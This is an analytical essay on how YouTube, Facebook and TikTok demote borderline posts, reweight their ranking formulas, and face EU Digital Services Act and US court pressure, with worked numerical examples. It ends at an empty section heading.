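Since 2011, YouTube has used classifiers to identify racy or violent videos and keep them out of recommendations. In January 2019, it announced that it would also recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as by promoting a fake cure for a serious illness. It expected the change to affect less than 1% of videos. Those videos would stay on the site, and people could still find them through search or see them recommended if they subscribed to the channel.

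According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, up to nine outside evaluators assess each sampled video, and doctors judge some medical claims. Models trained on these assessments then rate other videos. By December 2019, YouTube had made more than 30 changes and reported a 70% fall in the time Americans spent watching allowed but unwanted videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. It compared four weeks in September and October with January, when it began making the changes.

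The total time spent watching these videos must have fallen by less than 70%, unless viewing from other sources fell just as sharply. For example, if recommendations from unfamiliar channels had accounted for 40% of the viewing time and nothing else changed, the total would have fallen by 28%. YouTube didn't report a comparison group, so changes in the news or in what people uploaded may have contributed to the fall. It presumably measured the fall with the same models it used for demotion, so the result probably leaves out any videos the models missed.

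In March 2021, YouTube extended the policy to every country where it operates. It now says that its goal is to keep borderline videos recommended from unfamiliar channels below 0.5% of views, and that this share may go up and down. That limit is about six times the 0.08–0.09% of views that YouTube says go to videos that break its rules.

Gillespie suspects that demotion lets platforms keep profiting from the people who seek out such posts. YouTube replies that its advertising rules keep ads off many borderline videos, so it loses a chance to earn money whenever someone watches one of them. That answers part of the suspicion, but someone who comes for a conspiracy video may stay to watch other videos that carry ads.

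### Facebook's move to personal preferences

Facebook published its first list of demotions in September 2021. New America's *Facebook Releases Information on Algorithmic Content Ranking, but More Transparency Is Needed* (2021) calls it the first comprehensive set of ranking policies from any internet platform, but criticises the company for not showing how demotion affected the spread of harmful posts.

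Facebook's list of demotion guidelines has become much shorter. According to the change log in Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*, Facebook dropped its guideline on borderline posts in October 2023 in favour of personalised ranking. In July 2025 it dropped 14 more, including those on suspicious virality, unsafe reporting about suicide, and posts by people who repeatedly break the rules. It still demotes posts that probably violate its rules. It also makes suggestive photographs, profanity, gore and borderline hate speech less visible to people who prefer not to see them, according to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*.

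Personalised demotion shows people fewer posts they dislike without hiding those posts from people who like them, but it does little to change creators' incentives. Suppose 30% of users prefer not to see suggestive photographs and Facebook shows them 80% fewer. A photograph's total reach falls by only 24%. In the earlier example, a post at the limit would still get 1,520 likes, comments and shares, compared with 1,000 for a harmless one. The actual loss of engagement would probably be even smaller, because people who dislike such photographs already engage with them less.

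A fault in Facebook's ranking provided rare evidence of how much its demotions achieve. The Verge reported in March 2022, citing an internal document, that engineers had noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed the previous October. The ranking system was failing to demote posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly found to be spreading false claims, and views of misinformation rose by as much as 30% worldwide. At times the system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The surge faded and returned several times before engineers fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. Meta said it had detected inconsistencies on five occasions and that the resulting increases in its internal measures were small and temporary.

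Those views rose by 30% at the peak of the fault. If demotion had failed completely by then, it normally cut them by about 23%. If it had failed only partly, the normal cut was larger. Outsiders could not have worked out either figure, and Meta's public change log doesn't list the fault.

### TikTok's eligibility rules

Under its current guidelines, TikTok either makes a video eligible for the For You feed or keeps it out entirely, rather than relying on a gradual penalty. The skateboard jump that risks only bruises, for example, is kept out. If a creator gets 90% of their views from the feed, an ineligible video loses 90% of its reach, which is more than enough to make it a bad investment in the earlier example.

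The drawback of a sharp cutoff is that it adds a second limit, on eligibility, inside the limit on what is allowed. If engagement keeps rising as posts get more provocative, creators do best by posting just inside the eligibility limit. Zuckerberg's argument against stricter content rules therefore applies to stricter eligibility rules too.

### When the harm is in the sequence

Eligibility rules and bans on dangerous content both apply to one video at a time. In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that might be harmful when watched repeatedly. According to a letter from US senators Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026), the changes concerned subjects such as sadness, loneliness and extreme dieting. This was the safety change that TikTok withheld from 10% of its American users without disclosing it.

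On 25 January 2022, TikTok placed a 16-year-old who died the following month in the group without the safeguard in its experiment, according to an internal document that Bloomberg revealed in August 2026 (Carville, 2026, *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment*). It described the experiment's design as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users.

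In the last two weeks, the teenager saw about 540 videos a day. Nearly 400 of them (73%) had distressing themes but broke no rule, and as many as 54 broke the rules. If TikTok had removed every violating video, about four-fifths of the rest would still have been distressing. Demoting borderline videos might not have helped much either, because a song about loneliness is not close to breaking any rule. Seeing hundreds of such videos a day may still be harmful, even if a single one is harmless to most people.

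Prevalence would also miss a feed like this, because it leaves out permitted videos and averages over all users. If one user in 1,000 had a feed where 10% of views were of violating videos, that would add only 0.01 percentage points to the platform's overall figure.

A limit on repetition deals with the problem more directly. If TikTok had allowed at most two distressing videos in any ten recommendations, and its software had recognised them all, their share would have fallen from 73% to 20%. YouTube has a limit of this kind for teenagers. With outside advisers, it identified videos that are harmless to watch once but may cause problems when repeated, including those that idealise certain body weights or show intimidation. Google's *Investing to protect teen wellbeing on YouTube* describes spreading such videos out in teenagers' viewing worldwide. A limit on repetition would also let someone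 who finds the recovery diary useful see it without getting 50 more like it.

TikTok told Bloomberg that it invests heavily in detecting and removing violating posts. It said the 2022 test was routine and that it had since refined its testing, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*. In October 2026, New York's attorney general added the experiment to a lawsuit against the company. TikTok replied in a court filing that some users may keep the original version during tests but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them, according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026). Although those users' feeds got no worse, TikTok chose not to give them an available version designed to be safer.

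Platforms have good reason to test safety features. The Chinese platform that told people to go to bed learned that its reminders increased late-night use only because it kept a comparison group that didn't receive them. The size and length of TikTok's test are harder to defend. TikTok's own document recommended a control group of under 1% and a test of seven days, instead of up to a year. A former leader in its trust and safety team told Bloomberg that the test should also have excluded minors and suicide content.

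TikTok could have learned almost as much from a smaller control group. If 60% of users open the app on a given day, a control group of 15 million gave TikTok an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.04 percentage points in that day's share. With 1.5 million, it would have had the same chance of detecting a change of 0.11 points. The published accounts do not include the experiment's results, such as whether the safeguard reduced the number of distressing videos people saw. The senators asked TikTok for those results.

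New York also alleges that thousands of TikTok users, including children, tried to turn on safety tools and were given ones that didn't work. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Jones, 2026) reports that one of these tools was meant to reset recommendations. If true, this would be harder to justify than the earlier test, because these people had asked for protection and believed they had it.

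### Free expression and secrecy

Macdonald and Vaughan judge demotion by the standards that human rights treaties set for restrictions on speech. A restriction must be clear enough for people to predict what it covers, must have a legitimate aim, and must be necessary and proportionate. Private companies do not have the same obligations as governments, but Macdonald and Vaughan argue that these companies have enough influence that they should respect the same standards.

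Defenders of demotion reply that it restricts speech less than removal does, since the post stays up. They add that nobody has a right to be recommended and that every ranking system puts some posts below others. These are good reasons not to treat every low score as censorship, but they are weaker when a platform singles out a category of lawful speech and most people find posts through the feed, since few will then see anything in that category. Meta's personalised approach is more proportionate than demoting posts for everyone, even though it does less to discourage creators.

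Demotion is also easier to hide than removal. Users can see that a post of theirs is gone, but a demoted post just gets fewer views. Gillespie points out that no post has a "normal" reach to compare against, because its audience depends on who shares it early and what else is in the news. Users call hidden demotion "shadowbanning", but that word originally meant making someone invisible to everyone else. Platforms can therefore deny shadowbanning while admitting elsewhere that they reduce the reach of some posts.

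A penalty can be very hard to detect. Suppose a creator's views vary enough that one post in six gets at least 4.5 times the median. If the platform halved the reach of suggestive posts, the creator would have to compare about 74 suggestive posts with 74 ordinary ones to have an 80% chance of noticing.

Platforms have some reason to keep details private, since spammers who knew which signals a classifier used could avoid them. But platforms can name the guideline in a notice of demotion, which the Digital Services Act already requires in the EU, without explaining how the classifier works. It is less clear what a notice should include when demotion is personalised, because the same post may rank lower for one viewer and normally for another.

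Secrecy also undermines Zuckerberg's case for the penalty, because creators can't respond to a penalty they don't notice. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied 412 million Facebook comments and found that deleting a comment changed the commenter's behaviour, while hiding it had no significant effect. They compared comments that scored just above the thresholds at which software deleted or hid them with comments that scored just below. Comments on either side of a threshold are nearly identical, so any difference in what the commenters did next probably came from the deletion or hiding.

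Professional creators may respond more to demotion than people who comment on Facebook, because creators watch their audience numbers and commenters seldom do. If creators don't respond, demotion reduces the audience for borderline posts but not the number uploaded. Moderators would then have more time to reach each post, but they would have just as many posts to judge, as well as appeals from creators who learn that a platform has demoted their work.

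## Changing the ranking, by choice and under legal pressure

Demotion lowers the scores of chosen posts, but the rest of the formula still rewards whatever people click and share. A platform can also change the formula by giving weight to something other than engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest public account of how firms have tried this. It reports a day-long workshop with 18 participants, most of them from seven large platforms. Much of what the platforms reported is anonymous, so outsiders can't check it, but leaked documents and company posts support many of the claims.

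Jonathan Stray, one of the paper's authors, says in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that nobody has ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015. The practical question is how much weight to give signals other than engagement.

### Predicting survey answers

Like YouTube with its star ratings, other platforms use the few survey answers they collect to predict every user's answer. They add the prediction to the score as another weighted term, alongside the predicted likes and comments. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys. Stray points out that predicting a survey answer takes the same technology as predicting a click.

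Survey answers are hard to predict because platforms can record whether someone clicked on every view, but very few views produce a survey answer. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. If half of all posts would get a "yes", and predictions and answers follow bell curves, then about 64% of the tenth of posts with the highest predictions would get a "yes". More than a third of the posts chosen this way would not. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some subjects than others, such as cats and politics.

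In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook began ranking political posts partly by how it predicted users would answer a "worth your time" survey question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The effect on retention is less clear. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but others did not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this.

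The method can fail because of how a question is worded. Most posts qualify as "worth your time", so the answers barely separate good posts from tolerable ones. People also answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry.

Platforms can get similar information more easily from the small "x" that lets people dismiss a post. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Even so, when it trained a model to predict dislikes and used it in ranking, the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10% and "worth your time" answers improved by 3.3%. Organised groups can abuse such buttons to bury posts by people they oppose, so some platforms cap how much this feedback affects ranking.

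### Scoring quality

A post's quality score is the same for every viewer. It may come from paid raters, a classifier trained on their ratings, or a simple formula. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Facebook has scored websites by their position in the network of links between sites and by how much traffic they get from outside Facebook. A site that is popular on Facebook but has few links and little other traffic is probably good at gaming the feed.

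Adding quality terms to a ranking formula can lower engagement at first and raise it later. Facebook kept a random group of users on a feed with fewer of these terms. After a month, the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active than they were. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos had lowered watch time by 0.5% after three weeks but eventually raised it.

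This delay matters because platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks. YouTube would have rejected its change after a two-week test. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee who also co-wrote the workshop paper, says it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse numbers now for a benefit two years away. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations by experts on recommender systems, therefore recommends that platforms run continuous experiments that exempt some users from changes for at least 12 months, and publish the results. A year would have been long enough for YouTube's change, though perhaps not for Facebook's.

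The evidence on retention covers only part of what the rules prohibit. In Facebook's experiment, the terms with the biggest effect were those against posts that disappoint people, such as clickbait and links to sites that exist to show advertisements. The experiment is weak evidence that a penalty on hate speech or nudity would also improve retention, and Cunningham's account of sensitive posts suggests it often would not.

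### Approval from people who usually disagree

Some platforms reward posts that appeal to people who seldom like the same things, a method researchers call bridging-based ranking. The system needs a record of who approved of what to work out who usually disagrees, but it doesn't need to assess what a post contains.

The best-known example ranks notes rather than posts. Community Notes, which Twitter launched as Birdwatch, lets users attach corrections to tweets and rate each other's notes. Leaving out differences in how generous raters are, its model is roughly

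rating = average + general helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

The model estimates the last three quantities from the ratings alone, and the platform shows notes with high general helpfulness. Suppose raters are at +1 or −1 and the average note gets 50% approval. A partisan note gets 90% approval from one side and 10% from the other. The model fits this with a slant of 0.4 and general helpfulness of zero. Another note gets 70% from both sides, so its slant is zero and its general helpfulness is 0.2. If four-fifths of raters are on the side that likes the partisan note, its overall approval is 74%, so a plain vote would rank it above the other note, but the model ranks it below.

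Twitter's researchers found that notes chosen this way scored better on helpfulness and on correcting false information. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality, with less bullying. These results on quality are encouraging, but Cunningham and colleagues report no results on retention.

Bridging is a poor way to enforce many written rules, because people who disagree about politics may enjoy the same posts that break them. Both sides could enjoy a dangerous stunt, or a joke about a minority that neither side likes. Bridging could also demote a campaign for an unpopular cause even though it breaks no rule. The method seems best suited to political hostility, where disagreement between groups is the problem.

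### Re-ranking by language models

A large language model can reorder a feed to match a written description of what it should favour. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, tested this on YouTube recommendations. They divided the viewing histories of 97 American adults into 9,848 overlapping sessions. For each session, a model received summaries of the last ten videos watched and of the 30 that YouTube recommended next, then reordered those 30.

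One prompt asked only for a good match with the person's history. Another also told the model to broaden the range of topics and political views, and to demote conspiratorial or extreme political videos. The table covers only sessions with right-leaning histories, because the data contained few conspiratorial or extreme videos from the left. It shows how often a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above a randomly chosen other video. Random ordering would give 50%.

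| Model | YouTube's order | Personalisation only | With written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 61% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 50% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8 | 48% | 62% | 29% |

With two of the three models, better personalisation moved these videos up the ranking, although nobody had asked the models to optimise for engagement. A ranking system can therefore promote unwanted posts just by matching people's histories closely. The written criteria reversed this for every model.

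The criteria also made the recommendations less personal. Ghasemian and colleagues took the candidate video most similar to the one the person watched next and measured how often it ranked above a random candidate. It did so 50% of the time in YouTube's order, 58–63% with personalisation only, and 51–55% with the criteria. The criteria therefore removed most of the gain from using a language model, but the ranking was still no worse than YouTube's on this measure.

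That doesn't show that engagement would stay as high. Nobody saw the new lists, and YouTube's system isn't designed to match videos by similarity. In the few sessions where the next video was among the 30 candidates, YouTube ranked it well above chance. A real trial would have to measure whether people watched less or stopped coming back.

This method can fail in other ways too. In a further test that separated topic from politics, the models mostly followed topic on abortion and immigration, but on elections they often followed partisanship without being told to. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 590 of 600 requests when the prompt asked for partisan videos, so a platform that switched models could change its feed without changing its criteria. The labels are also unreliable. When the researchers checked GPT-4o-mini's "problematic" labels, human judges agreed with only 62% of them.

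The cost of running the model may also limit the method. For each new list, the model reads forty summaries of up to 150 words, or as many as 6,000 words in total. For someone who watches 20 videos a day, that could reach 120,000 words a day. A platform could avoid most of this reading by having the model judge each video once and storing the result as a quality score, but the score couldn't take a viewer's history into account.

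### Facebook's civic and health posts

Facebook has gone furthest in removing engagement from the ranking of posts on particular subjects. Its ranking score used to include a bonus for posts likely to be reshared through long chains of users. Hagey and Horwitz reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that reducing this bonus for civic and health posts slowed the spread of false content in early tests, and that Facebook made the change for both subjects in spring 2020. In 2021, according to an internal document described by Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook stopped counting predicted comments and shares in the scores of civic posts.

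The 2018 points show how much this can matter. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a political post, a 2% chance of writing a significant comment and a 1% chance of resharing it. With one point for a like, 30 for a significant comment and five for a reshare, the post scores 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.75. A friend's holiday photograph with a 15% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a significant comment scores 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45. Without the points for comments and reshares, the political post scores 0.10 and ranks below the photograph, which scores 0.15.

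Facebook had reason to start with these subjects. Workshop participants from several companies had found that engagement and quality conflicted more for political and health posts, and two other platforms said they had also changed how they ranked them. A comment on a friend's photograph usually means that the commenter was pleased to see it, while a comment on a political post may well mean that the commenter was displeased.

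Facebook did not extend the change to everything, chiefly because of the expected loss of "meaningful social interactions", a measure consisting largely of comments and reshares. According to an April 2020 memo obtained by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg doubted the company could apply the change broadly, and would not launch it if that loss was material. A change that stopped rewarding comments and reshares was almost bound to lower the measure, whatever it did for users.

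The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that Facebook had also gotten poor results when it tested demoting civic posts much more heavily. Views of high-quality news publishers fell more than views of less trusted outlets, and complaints about misinformation rose. Zuckerberg dropped the plan in mid-2022. Unlike demoting a whole subject, removing the reward for comments and shares means good political posts can still rank high for other reasons.

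### What the Digital Services Act requires

Firms may also change their rankings because the law requires it. The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, and four of its articles directly concern ranking.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling the user. Article 34 requires them to assess the "systemic risks" that their design creates, including risks to minors, public health, elections and mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. These measures can include changing the recommender.

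None of these articles specifies what a platform must maximise. The European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, has to show that a particular design leaves a risk poorly assessed or controlled. It starts with a preliminary finding, which is an accusation rather than a ruling. The company can then inspect the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

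### Proceedings against TikTok, Meta and X

| Date | Company | Subject | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | Verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data | Fine of €120 million |
| January 2026 | X | Grok and the recommender system | Investigation opened |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| April 2026 | Meta | Children under 13 | Preliminary finding |
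| July 2026 | TikTok | Protection of minors | Preliminary finding |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| November 2026 | TikTok | Repetition in the For You feed | Preliminary finding |
| December 2026 | Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding |

The only penalty in the table did not concern ranking. On 15 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's proposals for fixing the breaches behind that penalty, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The inquiry into Grok, which had let users create sexualised images of real people, including children, was still unresolved in early December. At that time, Vergnolle (2026) asked in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* whether Europe needed new rules or better enforcement of its existing ones.

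The 6 November case against TikTok focuses most closely on the ranking itself. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, Martin (2026) reports that Commission officials called it their first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender and, as far as they knew, the first anywhere. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as some about sadness or dieting, because they were concerned about the effect of seeing hundreds in a row.

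The Commission says that TikTok's techniques for spreading out similar videos are ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stops having an effect after a while. It wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time.

This would be a real change to the objective, but there is little data to base it on. On most platforms, at most a few percent of users adjust the ranking controls, so a feed that relied only on explicit choices would have almost no data about everyone else. TikTok could use a model to predict what those users would choose, as firms do with survey answers, but the model would probably learn largely from viewing behaviour. Implicit signals would then still influence the feed, though they would serve a different goal.

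It would also be hard to show that a new ranking had improved people's health. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. An experiment would need about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. An average can also hide a large effect on a few vulnerable people. Engineers at YouTube have tried to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who do the most of it, which is a better target for a case about rabbit holes.

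A TikTok spokesperson called the Commission's earlier finding on addictive design "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025, and a fine of 6% of that would be about $11 billion.

The European Commission opened its case on Meta's design in May 2024 and issued a preliminary finding on 10 July 2026. The case covers infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and what the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) calls "highly personalised recommender systems". The most recent finding against Meta, on 3 December, concerns scam advertisements that the Commission says people in the EU saw billions of times. The remedies the Commission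 suggests for them are mostly conventional moderation, including verifying advertisers and training reviewers.

The Commission has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend posts to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. Its effect depends largely on the word "solely", because a feed that gave even 1% of its weight to survey answers would not rely solely on engagement. By Stray's account, no large platform relies solely on engagement now.

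### Design and speech in American courts

American law makes it hard to sue a platform over what its users post. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of other people's speech, and the First Amendment protects the platform's own editorial choices. Plaintiffs have therefore argued that the product's design injured them. On this view, infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications are the company's own work, so it can be liable for them whatever users post, just as a carmaker can be liable for faulty brakes.

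In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury accepted this argument against Meta and YouTube in a young user's case and awarded $6 million in damages, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury found Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. Meta disputes this finding in the appeal it filed in July, and YouTube appealed within days. A New Mexico jury also found against Meta in March, in the state's child-safety case.

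Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company but warns its critics to think about what they are applauding. Scrolling seldom hurts anyone by itself. An endless feed of cookery videos might waste an evening, but it probably wouldn't lead anyone to sue over depression. If the harm depends on which posts the feed delivers, holding a company liable for the feed's design comes close to holding it liable for the posts.

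The distinction between design and content is clearer for 3 a.m. notifications than for ranking, because a notification can wake a child whatever it contains, while a ranking system only chooses posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated feeds that apply a platform's content standards as protected expression, but it did not decide whether feeds that respond solely to user behavior are protected too. A company that ranked by engagement alone might therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one that built its content rules into its ranking score.

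Even if the verdicts are upheld, they won't specify what engineers should maximise. Damages make a risky design more expensive, and the company decides how to respond. It might change the ranking, or leave the formula alone and add age checks or warnings. Settlements can be more specific, though Commission officials told Martin that TikTok's recent settlement with Alabama did not address the recommender in as much depth as their own case.

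### The risk that regulators choose content

To limit how many sad videos someone sees in a row, TikTok has to decide which videos are sad, and the Commission has to decide whether TikTok has done so well enough. So although Commission officials stress that the TikTok case is not about removing posts, it gives a public authority influence over how far lawful videos about grief or dieting can spread. The next government might want to use that influence on videos about strikes or immigration.

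The objection is stronger because the standard is unclear. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so a company may not know what result it has to achieve. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) makes the related argument that the legal basis for telling Meta to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented" is contestable, and that the decision is easier to understand as strategy and symbolism.

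Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, wants binding rules on design instead of quick fixes. Legislation would at least let a parliament debate the standard in public. But if the rules listed particular subjects, the problem of choosing content would remain.

Some duties avoid that problem. A regulator could require platforms to honour a "not interested" tap for a year, or to limit repetition on any subject unless the user asks for more. Moehring and colleagues propose measures that include publishing ranking weights and the metrics firms use to judge their ranking teams. None of these duties requires an official to decide whether a video is too sad. They are less precise, however, since a limit on every subject would also interrupt someone who is happy to watch only football.

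### Chronological feeds as a substitute

Moehring and colleagues argue that chronological order is not the only alternative to today's feeds. They count more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 35 American states in 2023 and 2024, some of which endorse chronological order. Many proposed laws treat a chronological feed as neutral because neither the company nor the state chooses what comes first.

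Ordering a feed by time rewards people for posting often. An account that posts every half hour has 48 chances a day to be at the top, while someone who spends a week on one article has one chance that week. Spammers can exploit this more easily than they can fake engagement.

Chronological feeds reduce use. In Bandy and Lazovich's Twitter experiment, people with chronological feeds saw about 38% fewer posts a day, so they saw fewer abusive posts in total even though the rate of abusive posts was slightly higher. A regulator who required chronological feeds to reduce exposure to abuse would be relying on people using Twitter less.

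Offering a chronological feed as an option has less effect, because few people choose it. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the ranked feed. Defaults matter far more. When Meta let people choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. Moehring and colleagues therefore want the default feed for minors to be designed for their long-term benefit, and to be non-personalised only where a platform doesn't know enough about what that benefit is.

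## Relaxing the written rules

A platform can also close the gap by relaxing its rules to allow more of what the feed already promotes. If it allows posts it used to ban, there are fewer violations to find, whether or not users see anything different.

### The effect on prevalence

Suppose 300 of every 100,000 views on a platform go to violating posts, 200 of them to insults against ethnic or religious groups and 100 to threats. The prevalence of violating posts is then 0.3%. If the firm decides to allow the insults, prevalence immediately drops to 0.1%, even though no feed has changed.

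The feeds will probably change, because classifiers stop removing the insults and the system ranks them like any other post. If views of the insults triple to 600, the firm will still report a prevalence of 0.1%, though under the old rule it would have had to report 0.7%.

A firm could show both effects by having staff label each sampled post under both the old and new rules for a year after a rule change. This would add one question to work they already do.

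### What Meta changed in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Zuckerberg (2025) announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* that Meta would "get back to our roots around free expression". The company removed restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender. Its rewritten policy on hateful conduct lets users allege that gay or transgender people are mentally ill, and argue for keeping people out of military, police or teaching jobs because of their gender. Meta still banned threats of violence and Holocaust denial.

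The changes to enforcement may have mattered more than those to the rules. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company kept searching for illegal and high-severity violations, but relied more on user reports for less severe ones. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes until it could improve them. It raised the level of confidence that other systems needed to remove a post, and required several layers of review for some removals. Meta continued to hide bullying and some other harmful posts from teenagers without waiting for reports.

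Nexus Project's *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026) adds that Meta stopped demoting posts its systems flag as possibly breaking the rules. But Meta's public list of the content it demotes still includes posts that probably break the rules. Both accounts could be right if Meta now requires more confidence before it demotes a post.

In the United States, Meta also replaced professional fact-checkers with Community Notes, the system of user-written corrections that began on Twitter. A fact-checker's "false" rating had reduced a post's reach, but a note does not. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* reports that Meta brought political posts back into its recommendations. Because this ranking change came in the same package as the new rules, the effects of the rules are hard to isolate.

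### The argument for looser rules

Meta's main argument was that it was removing too many harmless posts. In December 2024, it was taking down millions of items a day. It estimated that one or two of every ten of these removals may have been mistakes, not counting action against large spam attacks. Zuckerberg accepted that the new approach would "catch less bad stuff" in return for fewer wrongful removals.

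Catching slightly more hateful posts can mean wrongly flagging many more harmless ones. In *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech*, Olivier Boutin, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked Christopher whether it is better to catch 95% of hateful posts while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones, or to catch 99% while wrongly flagging 5%. If 1,000 posts in a million are hateful, the stricter system catches 40 more of them and wrongly flags about 40,000 more harmless posts.

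The other argument was about legitimacy. Zuckerberg said that governments and the established media had pushed to censor more and more, and called the 2024 election a "cultural tipping point". Some groups with no stake in Meta agreed in part. EFF (2025), a digital rights organisation, welcomed the admission that automated flagging causes mistakes, and noted reports that such mistakes had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. It hoped that Meta would apply the lighter restrictions evenly, not just to contested topics in American politics.

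Meta had wrongly removed content, but critics suspected a simpler motive for the changes. SPLC's *How Meta’s policy updates could encourage hate and threaten democracy* points out that Meta gave $1 million to Donald Trump's inauguration, and that Trump said the changes were "probably" a response to his threats against Zuckerberg.

Wrongful removals are mainly a reason to raise removal thresholds or improve classifiers, which a platform can do without changing what it bans. Meta reports in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that newer systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Narrowing a rule needs a different justification, namely that people should be free to say what the rule prohibited.

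### Meta's own results

Removals fell quickly. Facebook acted against 3.4 million items for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of that quarter, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75%.

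The number of mistakes can fall without moderation becoming more accurate. If 15% of a firm's removals are wrong, it makes 1.5 million mistakes when it removes 10 million posts and 750,000 when it removes 5 million. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first worldwide error rates, which were just under 10% of removals on Facebook and 13% on Instagram. These are at the lower end of the range Meta had estimated for December 2024, so much of the early improvement may have come from removing less. Instagram's rate had fallen to about 8% by mid-2026.

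Meta says that prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. Violent and graphic content on Facebook is the main exception.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such posts, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly changes to how reviewers label samples |
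| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The reported figure tripled in 18 months, but no one can tell how much of that increase users would have noticed. Meta acknowledged in August 2025 that its efforts to reduce mistakes had raised prevalence in the second quarter. The later change in labelling could have raised the figure without any change in the feed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) says this had happened once before. In March 2026 Meta said it would also begin using AI to help measure prevalence, which makes the newest figures even harder to compare with the old ones.

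Meta also says that the prevalence of hateful conduct has not risen since 2025. But Meta narrowed its hateful conduct policy, so prevalence could have stayed level even if views of the posts that are still banned rose. Suppose the newly allowed posts had accounted for a fifth of hateful views. In an unchanged feed, prevalence would have fallen by a fifth. If it stayed level instead, views of the posts that are still banned must have risen by a quarter. The true share might be much smaller than a fifth, and Meta has not published it.

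### Threats against members of Congress

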